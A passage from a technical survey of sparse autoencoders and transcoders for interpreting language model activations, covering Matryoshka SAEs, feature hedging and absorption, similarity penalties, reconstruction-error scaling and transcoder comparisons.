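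The Matryoshka SAE also seems to reduce composition. Its latents' directions are less similar to one another than BatchTopK's. Meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of the largest BatchTopK SAE and 42% for the matching Matryoshka SAE, so a good deal of shared structure remained.

The Matryoshka design made no clear difference on models that play chess and Othello, where researchers can read the true features off the board. It recovered board positions about as well as other designs at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model's activation vectors have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 or more is proportionally large.

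### Hedging as the cost of small prefixes

The Matryoshka design relies on a small prefix learning the parent feature correctly when it has no latent for the child. *Broken Latents* gives early evidence against this assumption. In a toy model with a parent, two children and an unrelated feature, an SAE with a single latent learned a mixture of the parent and both children.

The reason is that squared error rewards an imperfect guess about a missing feature over no guess at all. Suppose again that the parent occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on 10%. A single latent fires at a fixed strength of 1 whenever the parent is present, and its decoder direction is d. The average error is

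0.3 ‖p − d‖² + 0.1 ‖p + c − d‖²

The best d is p + 0.25c, the average of the inputs on which the latent fires, because the child is present on a quarter of them. Its error is 0.075, compared with 0.1 for the correct direction p. If the SAE is tied, so that the latent's activation also depends on its direction, the child's share rises to about 0.3 in this example.

David Chanin, Tomáš Dulka and Adrià Garriga-Alonso named this effect in *Feature Hedging*. In one of their toy models, the child feature was present on a fifth of the parent's inputs, and the trained latent's component along the child's direction was about a quarter as large as its component along the parent's. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this mixing, because the latent fires on the same tokens whether or not it includes the child's direction.

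Hedging can occur even when neither feature implies the other. If two features tend to occur together, a latent for one may take on part of the other. In this case, a strong enough L1 penalty can prevent the mixing, because the mixed latent would also fire on inputs with only the second feature. If the features tend to exclude each other, the latent takes on a negative component of the other. In all these toy models, hedging disappeared when the SAE had a latent for each feature.

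To measure hedging in language models, the researchers took a trained SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. They also trained the original SAE for just as long without adding latents. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

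On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still occurred in SAEs with 65,536. In one case, the new latent represented references to CSS stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most represented the HTML attribute "rel", which such references use. BatchTopK SAEs had more hedging than L1 SAEs.

These results are a problem for the Matryoshka SAE because its first prefix is in effect a narrow SAE. The 2,048-latent prefix in the main Gemma experiment is well within the range where hedging was strong. A child feature contributes more to the parent's latent when it occurs with the parent more often. "Short" makes up only a small part of all words that begin with S, so it should add little to the "starts with S" latent. A more common child, such as "begins with a small s", could add much more.

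### Rebalancing the Matryoshka loss

The larger prefixes already counteract hedging to some extent. In the example, suppose that the full SAE also has a latent for the child. If the parent's latent has the direction p + hc, the child's latent can supply the missing (1 − h)c when both features are present, but nothing removes the unwanted hc when the parent occurs alone. The full reconstruction therefore has an error of 0.3h². If we give the small prefix the weight β and the full SAE the weight 1, the total error is

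β (0.3h² + 0.1(1 − h)²) + 0.3h²

and the best h is 0.1β / (0.4β + 0.3):

| Weight β on the small prefix | Best share h of the child's direction |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 1 (original Matryoshka loss) | 0.14 |
| Small prefix only | 0.25 |

Reducing β lowers hedging but weakens the protection against absorption, because the extra error of 1 that absorption causes in the small prefix adds only β to the total loss.

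*Feature Hedging* proposes choosing weights between these extremes. Absorption adds a negative part of the child's direction to the parent's encoder and hedging adds a positive one, so at the right weight they can cancel out. In a toy model with three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect latents. When the children differed in frequency, no single weight suited all of them. At the best compromise, the parent's latent still showed slight hedging towards the most common child and slight absorption by the rarest.

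Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and five prefixes on Gemma-2-2B. They gave the full SAE a weight of 1 and multiplied it by a constant for each successively smaller prefix. A constant of 0.75, for example, gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 and 0.32. They trained ten SAEs for each constant, more repeats than most papers on SAE designs report.

A constant of about 0.75 kept absorption low and gave less splitting than either an ordinary SAE or the original Matryoshka SAE. It also improved results on two of SAEBench's other tests. Higher constants did better on one test, the removal of spurious correlations, and the researchers could not explain why. Bussmann and colleagues had found that lower weights on small prefixes increased absorption, but they set each weight in proportion to the number of latents a prefix adds. With their usual five prefixes, that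 would roughly halve the weight at each step, a much steeper reduction than a constant of 0.75 gives.

### A wrong L0 can also mix features

Making an SAE wider doesn't guarantee clean latents if too few of them can be active at once. Later in 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reported that setting the wrong L0, the average number of latents active per input, also causes SAEs to mix features.

A small example shows how this can happen when L0 is too low. Suppose two perpendicular features, a and b, each occur alone on 10% of inputs and together on another 10%, always at strength 1. A tied TopK SAE has two latents but can use only one per input. If the latents match the features exactly, the SAE leaves out one feature whenever both occur, for an average squared error of 0.1. The error drops to about 0.04 if one latent keeps the direction b and the other turns about 32 degrees from a towards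 b. The turned latent is then used both for inputs with a alone and for inputs with both features, though it matches neither exactly. With two active latents per input, the SAE could reconstruct every input using the correct directions.

Nobody knows how many features a typical activation vector contains, so it's hard to tell whether an L0 of 40 is too low. *Feature Hedging* gives limited evidence on this. In its experiments, very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but width mattered far more.

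### Penalties on overlapping latents

Training can also discourage absorption by penalizing latents with similar directions. In the earlier example, a latent that has absorbed the parent has the direction (p + c)/√2 and a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's latent. Separate latents for the two features have a similarity of 0.

OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalizes the cosine similarity between decoder directions. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) credits it with reducing absorption while preserving reconstruction, but objects that it handles absorption only indirectly, since the gaps arise in the encoder. *C²R* is inconsistent about splitting. It describes OrtSAE as a method against splitting but marks the problem as unsolved in its comparison table.

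Whether a penalty reduces absorption depends on which directions it compares. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a two-level SAE with a penalty that pushes each latent's encoder weights to be perpendicular to the other latents' decoder directions. In this example, absorption already meets that condition. The parent's encoder weights p − c are perpendicular to the child's decoder direction p + c, because (p − c) · (p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the child's encoder weights c are perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction p. So the penalty can't distinguish absorption from separate latents here. A second term should help, because it makes the top level reconstruct the input on its own, as in the Matryoshka SAE.

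Jin and colleagues instead penalize latents with similar decoder directions, based on their activations over a whole batch. For each latent, their method, C²R, finds the other latent with the most similar decoder direction. It computes each one's batch norm, the square root of its summed squared activations over the batch, and adds the two norms. The penalty is this sum multiplied by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions, so it is zero when they are perpendicular.

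Batch norms can reverse the preference for absorption. In a batch of 100 tokens from the earlier example, 30 have the parent alone and 10 have both features:

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Summed activations (L1) | 40 + 10 = 50 | 30 + 14.1 = 44.1 |
| Sum of batch norms | √40 + √10 = 9.49 | √30 + √20 = 9.95 |

The L1 penalty is lower with full absorption, while the sum of batch norms is lower with separate latents.

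Jin and colleagues describe this as a theoretical guarantee under a condition, and the condition is important. In their formula, the sum of the norms decreases at first as absorption grows from zero, and increases only above the level

1 / (1 + √(A/C))

A is the parent's summed squared strength on the tokens where it occurs alone, and C is the child's summed squared strength. In the example A/C is 3, so the sum of norms is lowest, at 9.20, when absorption is 37%. Minimising the sum alone would therefore favour partial absorption over none. The similarity factor counteracts this because it shrinks as the two directions become perpendicular.

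The level is usually lower in real SAEs, because most parents occur much more often without a given child than with it. In their own SAEs with 65,536 latents, Jin and colleagues found a median A/C of about 82, which puts the level at 10%. Of 4,555 pairs of latents with absorption, 88.1% were above their level, so reducing absorption would also reduce the norms. They call the other pairs marginal cases with little absorption.

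Another difficulty is that absorbing latents may not be similar to the parent's latent. The latent for "short" that Chanin and colleagues studied had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe. If its similarity with the main S latent were about the same, C²R would multiply the penalty on that pair by only 0.014. C²R might not compare the two at all, since the closest latent to "short" could be one for another word about length. Even so, Jin and colleagues report that C²R reduces both splitting and absorption without harming reconstruction.

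Penalties on similarity also make composition harder to measure. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes another hierarchical design, measures composition as Bussmann and colleagues do, by averaging the similarity between each latent's direction and the closest other latent's direction. A method that penalizes this similarity will almost automatically improve the score, even if its latents match the model's features no better.

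### Masking words and reusing latents

Two methods from 2026 modify the training of the Matryoshka SAE. In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replace 30% of the tokens in the training text with "..." before the language model processes it, then train the SAE on the resulting activations. They expect this to separate features that often occur together, giving the SAE less opportunity to merge them.

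They trained Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B and measured absorption with SAEBench's test. On this scale, 100 means no absorption:

| L0 | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking removed about 40% of the remaining absorption at an L0 of 20 and about half at an L0 of 40. At the two higher L0 settings, absorption was slightly worse with masking. On Pythia-160M, masking helped at all four settings. The paper reports a single score for each setting, so it's hard to know whether differences of one or two points would persist if the SAEs were retrained. The abstract claims improvements across SAE architectures, but all the experiments use the Matryoshka design.

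It isn't obvious why masking should help with first letters. Replacing the words around "short" changes its activation vector, but "short" still always begins with S, so the child feature implies the parent as strictly as before. Masking could help in another way, such as by making the activations more varied. Narayanaswamy and colleagues also did not measure hedging, which could be strong in SAEs as narrow as theirs.

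Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to find a core of useful latents and reuse them. They start with SAEBench's Matryoshka SAE and score each latent in the smallest prefix by its estimated effect on the language model's predictions. The score is the latent's activation times the gradient of the prediction loss along the latent's direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score, fix these latents' encoder directions, and train everything else from scratch.

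After seven rounds, 197 latents had been in the core at the end of both round six and round seven. Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new SAEs around these latents at several levels of sparsity. As a check, they trained another SAE around 197 random encoder directions. That SAE almost stopped using its core during training, while the one with the selected core kept using it.

The paper's charts show less absorption than in the original Matryoshka SAE, but the text gives no figures. This may be partly because the main version doesn't count core latents towards the sparsity limit. A core latent can then fire without taking another latent's place, so absorbing it doesn't make room for another. The comparison is also uneven, because the SAE can use more latents in total. A second version with the usual limit showed similar trends. Fixing the encoder directions also prevents a parent latent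 from acquiring a new −c component during later training, although it keeps any gaps that its direction already produced.

The method takes a lot of compute because each of its seven rounds trains a full SAE on 500 million tokens. At the lowest L0 values, the latents also became much harder for a language model to describe.

### Which results have other groups checked?

The Matryoshka SAE has the strongest outside support. Karvonen and Nanda worked on both SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper, so the agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. *Feature Hedging* provides a better check, through an experiment with ten SAEs per setting that included both an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and the original Matryoshka SAE. None of its three researchers worked on the Matryoshka paper, and although they mainly criticize nesting, they accept that it counteracts absorption. One of them, Chanin,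 helped write SAEBench's absorption test, so the measurement itself is not independent.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues trained their own Matryoshka SAEs and also found little absorption, but they did not compare them with SAEs that lacked nesting. Martin-Linares and Ling used SAEBench's published SAEs as their baseline and did not train new ones.

The favourable results for masking, distillation and C²R come from the groups that proposed these methods. The Gemma-2-2B tests of the Matryoshka SAE, the rebalanced loss, masking and distillation all used layer 12 and measured absorption on first-letter tasks.

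## How much of the activation is still unexplained?

Newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better than the original ReLU design at the same sparsity, but they often leave between a fifth and a third of the variance unexplained. Each increase in an SAE's width reduces this error by less, and part of the error barely shrinks.

### Gains from the newer designs

Gao and colleagues compared SAEs with 32,768 latents at equal L0. The TopK SAEs had lower reconstruction error than the L1-trained ReLU SAEs and about the same error as the Gated SAEs. The advantage of TopK over ReLU grew with width. It was also larger when measured by how well the language model predicted text from the reconstructions than by squared error.

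Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At every level of sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than Gated SAEs. They were at least as accurate as TopK SAEs and often slightly better.

SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) ranked the two in the opposite order. At an L0 below 100, its ranking by loss recovered, from best to worst, was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Between 100 and 500, the first five scored about the same, and p-annealing and ReLU were clearly behind. The newer designs therefore help most when few latents can be active, which is also when latents tend to be easiest to interpret.

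The differences among the newer designs are small compared with the error they share. In the earlier comparison of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, for example, the variance explained differed by two percentage points, and the better SAE left 28% unexplained.

### The scaling law and its floor

To find out how far extra width can reduce the error, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4's activations until the error stopped falling. They then fitted a formula for the error of an SAE with n latents, k of them active:

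L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the share of the variance left unexplained. The first term falls as n grows, while the second, the constant term mentioned earlier, doesn't depend on n. For k = 32 the formula simplifies to about 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20. It gives these shares of unexplained variance:

| k | 131,072 latents | 16.8 million latents | Unlimited latents |
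|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42% | 30% | 20% |
| 128 | 34% | 23% | 18% |

The figures for 16.8 million latents are extrapolations, because OpenAI did not have the compute to train its largest SAE until the error stopped falling. Halving the first term requires an SAE about 70 times as wide at k = 32 and about 23 times as wide at k = 128. Within the GPT-4 family, larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the SAEs got wider.

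The floor can't be a strict limit on all SAEs, because the SAE of unlimited width described earlier, with a latent for every possible activation, would have no error. The constant only describes the trend over the widths that researchers can train, and the true curve could keep falling very slowly.

Random noise in the activations would produce such a curve. As a check, the researchers trained SAEs on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions as GPT-2 Small's activations. Shi and colleagues report that the error fell roughly as n^(−0.04) on noise and as n^(−0.26) on the real activations, where n is the SAE's width. At these rates, halving the error takes an SAE about 33 million times as wide on noise, but only about 14 times as wide on the real activations. The error on noise therefore looks almost constant over any practical range of widths.

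Allowing more active latents lowers the error floor a little, but this has limits. With 512 active latents (k = 512) on GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, many latents fired on a large share of inputs and became noticeably harder to interpret, and the error no longer followed the formula.

### What the missing part cost GPT-4

Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their SAE with 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

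The same SAE's score of 98.2% on loss recovered makes it look much better than it is, because the baseline for that score is deleting the activations. Deleting them does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss. An SAE can therefore score close to 100% and still lose much of the improvement from the last 90% of training compute.

### Predicting the error from the activation

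Engels and colleagues tested whether the error can be predicted, which would be impossible if it were only random noise. They used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the TopK SAEs of a similar public collection, Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors from 300 texts, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each because those are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. They fitted their predictors on 150,000 of the vectors and tested them on the rest.

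They first predicted the size of the error, ‖x − x̂‖², from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation x plus a constant. These predictions accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in error size across models and SAEs, although they were less accurate in the first few and last few layers. In most layers, predictions from simpler information, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation vector or the number of active latents, were considerably less accurate.

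A missing latent would make the error predictable in this way. Suppose two perpendicular features, a and b, have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are present, and the SAE has a latent only for a. The squared error is then 9 on inputs with b and 0 on all others. The product 3b · x has the same values, so a weighted sum of the numbers in x predicts the squared error exactly.

The researchers then tried to predict the whole error vector by multiplying x by a matrix B and again adding a constant. This worked less well, accounting for 15% to 72% of the variation depending on the SAE, and typically about half. Shi and colleagues point out that these figures are averages that give every coordinate of the vector equal weight, however much it varies. "About half" is therefore not exactly the share of the total error that B can predict.

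In the example with two features, a matrix that keeps only the part of x along b would return the entire error. An SAE's cutoff can produce errors that no matrix reproduces. Take a latent that drops any strength below 0.63 and passes on higher values unchanged:

| Correct strength | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The best straight line through these four points accounts for only 39% of the variation in the error.

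Shrinkage alone doesn't seem to explain why the error is predictable. A reconstruction that is uniformly too weak leaves an error proportional to the activation x, so if shrinkage were the only cause, the predicted error vectors would have a cosine similarity close to 1 with x. The measured similarity was only about 0.5. The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but leaving out 19% of the squared length would shorten them equally without any shrinkage (0.9² = 0.81), and these SAEs leave out about that much.

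### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues use the matrix B to split the error into two parts:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

They measure the nonlinear part by adding Bx to the SAE's reconstruction and calculating how much of the variance in x remains unexplained. "Nonlinear" here means only that a linear function of x doesn't predict this part, and doesn't imply that the network stores nonlinear features.

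In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as width grew, provided that L0 stayed the same. The linear part shrank. For layer 20 and an L0 of about 60, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the total unexplained variance as 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317). The SAE with about 16,000 latents had linear and nonlinear errors of about equal size, so each should be about 15.5% of the variance. If the nonlinear part stays at that level, the curve implies the following:

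| Latents | Total unexplained | Linear part |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% | 16% |
| 131,072 | 25% | 10% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 19% | 3% |

By these estimates, extra width wouldn't reduce most of the error in an SAE with a million latents. The last row is the least certain because it depends on both trends continuing far beyond the widths anyone has tested.

The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. When a small SAE had a large error on a token, larger SAEs usually did too, and multiplying the size of the small SAE's error by a constant predicted the size of the larger SAEs' errors well. The nonlinear part of a token's error mostly stayed the same across SAE widths.

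The evidence that the nonlinear part stays constant is weaker outside the middle layers. In layers 5 and 19 of the smaller Gemma model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink somewhat as SAE width increased, but Gemma Scope has too few SAEs for those layers to confirm this. Raising L0 also reduced it.

The two parts of the error also differ modestly in other ways. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. A language model could also describe the linear-error SAE's latents better, by about five percentage points. If the nonlinear error consisted of ordinary features that the original SAE had missed, the SAE trained on it should have done about as well as the other. But both left over half of the variance unexplained, so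 the experiment doesn't show that the linear error consists mainly of ordinary features either.

### Does the missing part affect the model's behaviour?

Both parts of the error, including the nonlinear part, contain information that the language model uses. When Engels and colleagues added either one back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part added. In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-workers also traced circuits (groups of latents that together account for a particular behaviour) through a language model, and found that removing SAE errors severely disrupted them.

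The share of variance a component holds is an imperfect guide to its effect on a model's behaviour. In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Wes Gurnee and co-workers split a language model's representations of concepts into two components, the smaller of which held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. In one task, the model had to name an example of a category. When the researchers replaced the smaller component of one concept with that of another, the second concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the larger component. The experiment didn't test SAE errors, and no other group is known to have repeated it, but it shows that an SAE could explain over 90% of the variance and still miss the part that determines an answer.

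### Attempts to reduce the error

If the encoder chose the wrong latents or strengths, a better search over the same decoder directions should reduce the error. Engels and colleagues tried gradient pursuit, which starts with no active latents and repeatedly adds the direction that best matches the remaining error, adjusting the strengths as it goes. They allowed as many active latents as the original SAE had used. This search reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Designs that build a similar search into the SAE reconstruct better, though their latents may not be more accurate.

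The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation and the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block. In their second method, the researchers used SAE reconstructions of these three components to predict the error at layer 20. The predictions accounted for 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total. The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because they calculated the nonlinear error partly from that reconstruction.

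A larger improvement came from training SAEs on a narrower range of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens). These SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same widths at every L0 tested. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions also did less damage to its predictions.

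The idea is that an SAE with a fixed number of latents uses most of them for patterns common in its training text. If the text is all medical, rare medical concepts become common enough to get their own latents. O'Neill and colleagues report that the linear error fell and the remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear. One would expect this if the linear error had consisted largely of features the general SAEs had no latents for.

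Some of the gain may have little to do with medicine. About 94% of the examples came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, and the researchers had put all their data into a uniform format. An SAE trained on such text can use fewer latents by learning the format once. The method also gives up general coverage, so monitoring a model on all kinds of text would require many specialised SAEs and a way to choose between them.

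### Features that the SAE has not learned

Missing features are the best-supported explanation for the part of the error that shrinks as the autoencoder gets wider. In the fitted curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this part falls from about 12% of the variance at 16,384 latents to 3% at a million.

Even very wide SAEs lack latents for some concepts that the language model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in an SAE with 34 million latents, even though Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them. Rare concepts like these contribute little to the average error, so training only weakly favors giving each one a latent.

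This explanation fits the nonlinear error less well. Wider SAEs learn more features, so an error made up of missing features should shrink with width.

### Errors that the SAE introduces

Engels and colleagues think the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes in how an SAE represents the features it has learned. They describe the total error as the sum of features the SAE has no latent for, a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and errors the SAE introduces itself.

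To test whether their method can separate a dense component of the activations from errors the SAE introduces, they made artificial activations from an SAE's own reconstructions, so that every feature was known. They added noise to the activations to imitate the dense component, and noise to the SAE's output to imitate the introduced errors. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and their estimate of the introduced errors had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The method did not work on activations made from random directions, so it depends on some property of the directions that real SAEs learn.

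Because gradient pursuit failed, a weak encoder is unlikely to cause most of the introduced errors, as long as the search finds nearly the best combination of latents. A limit on the number of active latents could explain the results better. Suppose an activation contains 100 features and the SAE has a perfect latent for each, but may use only 60. It has to drop the 40 weakest, and which ones it drops depends on everything else in the input, so a matrix can't reproduce these choices. A better search with the same limit wouldn't help much, and neither would extra latents, except where one can represent a combination of several features. Only a higher L0 removes the problem directly, and it did reduce the nonlinear error. This explanation is still a guess, because the true number of features is unknown.

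### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE represents each feature as a single direction, but some concepts may need several dimensions. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. In two of the models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the circular part of an activation from one input to another had most of the effect of copying the layer's whole activation.

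Suppose a concept can lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE has latents evenly spaced around the circle. If it may use only one latent at a time, the average squared error is:

| Latents | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.01 |

With two active latents, the SAE needs only four directions (up, down, left and right) to reconstruct every point on the circle perfectly. If only one latent can be active, the SAE can only approximate the circle, and a closer approximation takes more latents, each responding to a small section. A researcher who looked at just one of these latents wouldn't see that it was part of a circle.

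The error in this example falls quickly as latents are added, so a circular feature doesn't set a lower limit on the error. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that curved features alone don't prove that such a limit exists. Features with more dimensions are harder to cover. Once there are enough latents to cover a ten-dimensional sphere closely, doubling their number would cut the error by only about 13%. Many such features could make the total error fall very slowly.

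In 2026, Usha Bhalla and co-workers tested five SAE designs, each at two widths and three levels of sparsity, on curved representations in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve until there were far more latents than the curve has dimensions. Single latents responded to sections of a curve. On the curve for calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. Newer designs therefore still break up curved features, but the researchers didn't report how much of the total error this causes.

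It is also hard to tell whether a circle is one feature. Prieto and co-workers showed in 2026 that a model can produce a similar circle by squeezing twelve related one-dimensional features, such as one per month, into a small space. GPT-2 Small has clear circles for days and months but correctly answers only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months, so a circle doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

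### Dense components

Activations may also contain information that is spread over many dimensions and present on nearly every input. An SAE would need many active latents to represent it, so an SAE trained with a limit on L0 tends to leave it out. Gao and colleagues suggested this explanation for their constant term, and their experiment with Gaussian noise shows that such a component would look like a floor on the reconstruction error.

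Splitting the SAE's error into linear and nonlinear parts gives a rough estimate of the dense component's size. If the component lies in its own part of the space, a matrix can pick it out, so it should appear as linear error that remains even at unlimited width. That error is estimated at about 3% of the variance at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The dense component could be smaller than this if some of the error the SAE introduces is also linearly predictable, or larger if some of the component overlaps with other features and is counted as nonlinear error.

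Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a second, dense path with only a few dimensions. It could carry the dense information and leave the latents for everything else. This might reduce the unexplained variance, but researchers would still have to work out what the second path represents.

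## Did transcoders fix the faults or change the task?

Transcoders mainly change the task. Researchers developed them to trace how a network computes its outputs, and did not present them as a fix for shrinkage, dead latents, splitting or absorption. A survey by Shi and colleagues puts transcoders in a different family from SAEs, among methods that replace a computation. Transcoder latents score higher than SAE latents on interpretability tests, and some versions also make smaller errors. But splitting and absorption persist, and none of the transcoder studies discussed here measures shrinkage.

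### How a transcoder works

Each layer of a transformer usually has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. A transcoder imitates the feed-forward block. For a block with input x and output y, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use an encoder and a decoder like those of an early SAE, with the loss

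L(x) = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(x)

Here ŷ is the transcoder's output and zᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i. The loss differs from the early SAE's only in its target, which is y instead of x. An SAE trained on the block's output takes y as input and reconstructs it, while a transcoder predicts y from x.

For example, suppose that one neuron in the block computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where u and v are the strengths of two features in the input. If v is 0, raising u from 0 to 1 doesn't change the neuron's output. If v is 1, the same change raises the output from 0 to 1. A researcher with one SAE before the block and another after it would find that the effect of u on the output depends on v. In a real block, thousands of such neurons can lie between a latent in the first SAE and a latent in the second. A transcoder latent can learn the neuron's whole calculation. Its encoder weights then show which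 input features affect it, and its decoder direction shows what it adds to the block's output.

The direct influence of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer is then a simple product:

activation of the earlier latent × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder weights)

If the earlier latent has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and the later one has the encoder weights (1, 0.5), the second factor is 1.0 on every input, so an activation of 2 contributes 2 and an activation of 5 contributes 5. Researchers can therefore study the connection without choosing a text. Dunefsky and colleagues also compared encoder weights with the model's vector for each token in its vocabulary. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, the best matches included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that it fires on Eastern European surnames.

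### The first comparison with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues wrote that their main aim was to trace circuits through feed-forward blocks in a way that holds across inputs. They compared transcoders with SAEs mainly to check that this benefit had no drawbacks.

In a blind test on Pythia-410M, researchers looked at the texts that most activated 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents. They found a clear pattern for 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among the latents with a clear pattern, 16 SAE latents but only 6 transcoder latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context.

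The researchers also replaced a feed-forward block in each of three small models with a transcoder, or replaced the block's output with an SAE's reconstruction of it. At equal sparsity, the transcoders harmed the models' predictions no more than the SAEs did, and often less. However, the researchers had chosen the learning rate for transcoders and used it for both, so better-tuned SAEs might have done as well.

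Circuit tracing worked in some cases. Using only activations and weights, without seeing any text, the researchers correctly guessed that one latent fired on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They also studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A handful of latents recovered most of the model's performance, and doing the same with neurons took many more of them. But adding the 24th latent sharply reduced performance, and even the full transcoder did not match the original block.

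### Skip transcoders

A feed-forward block may do some work that is close to a plain matrix multiplication, and a sparse set of latents is poorly suited to copying it. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore add a linear path from input to output:

ŷ = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

They trained these skip transcoders and ordinary SAEs on the same data. They scored latents with an automated test like the one in SAEBench. Each description came from 40 examples, and half of the 100 test texts activated the latent, so guessing would give 50%. With 32 active latents, the results were:

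| Model | Accuracy, SAE | Accuracy, skip transcoder | Rise in prediction loss, SAE | Rise in prediction loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Most of the gain in interpretability came from changing the task, because plain transcoders already scored 78.7% on Pythia-160M. The gain in fidelity came from the linear path that skip transcoders add. Plain transcoders raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did, and the gap was larger with 64 active latents (1.46% for plain transcoders against 0.79% for the SAE). *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) focuses on skip transcoders for this reason.

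The improvement in fidelity is hard to interpret because the linear path isn't sparse. If a block were entirely linear, a skip transcoder could reproduce it perfectly with no active latents, and researchers would learn nothing from the latents. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of W_skip to future work and did not report how much it explains by itself. On four layers of Gemma 2 2B, their skip transcoders explained 67% to 82% of the variance, compared with 17% to 22% for their SAEs. Their SAEs explained at least 58% on the other two models they tested this way, so the Gemma SAEs may have been unusually poor.

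### Cross-layer transcoders

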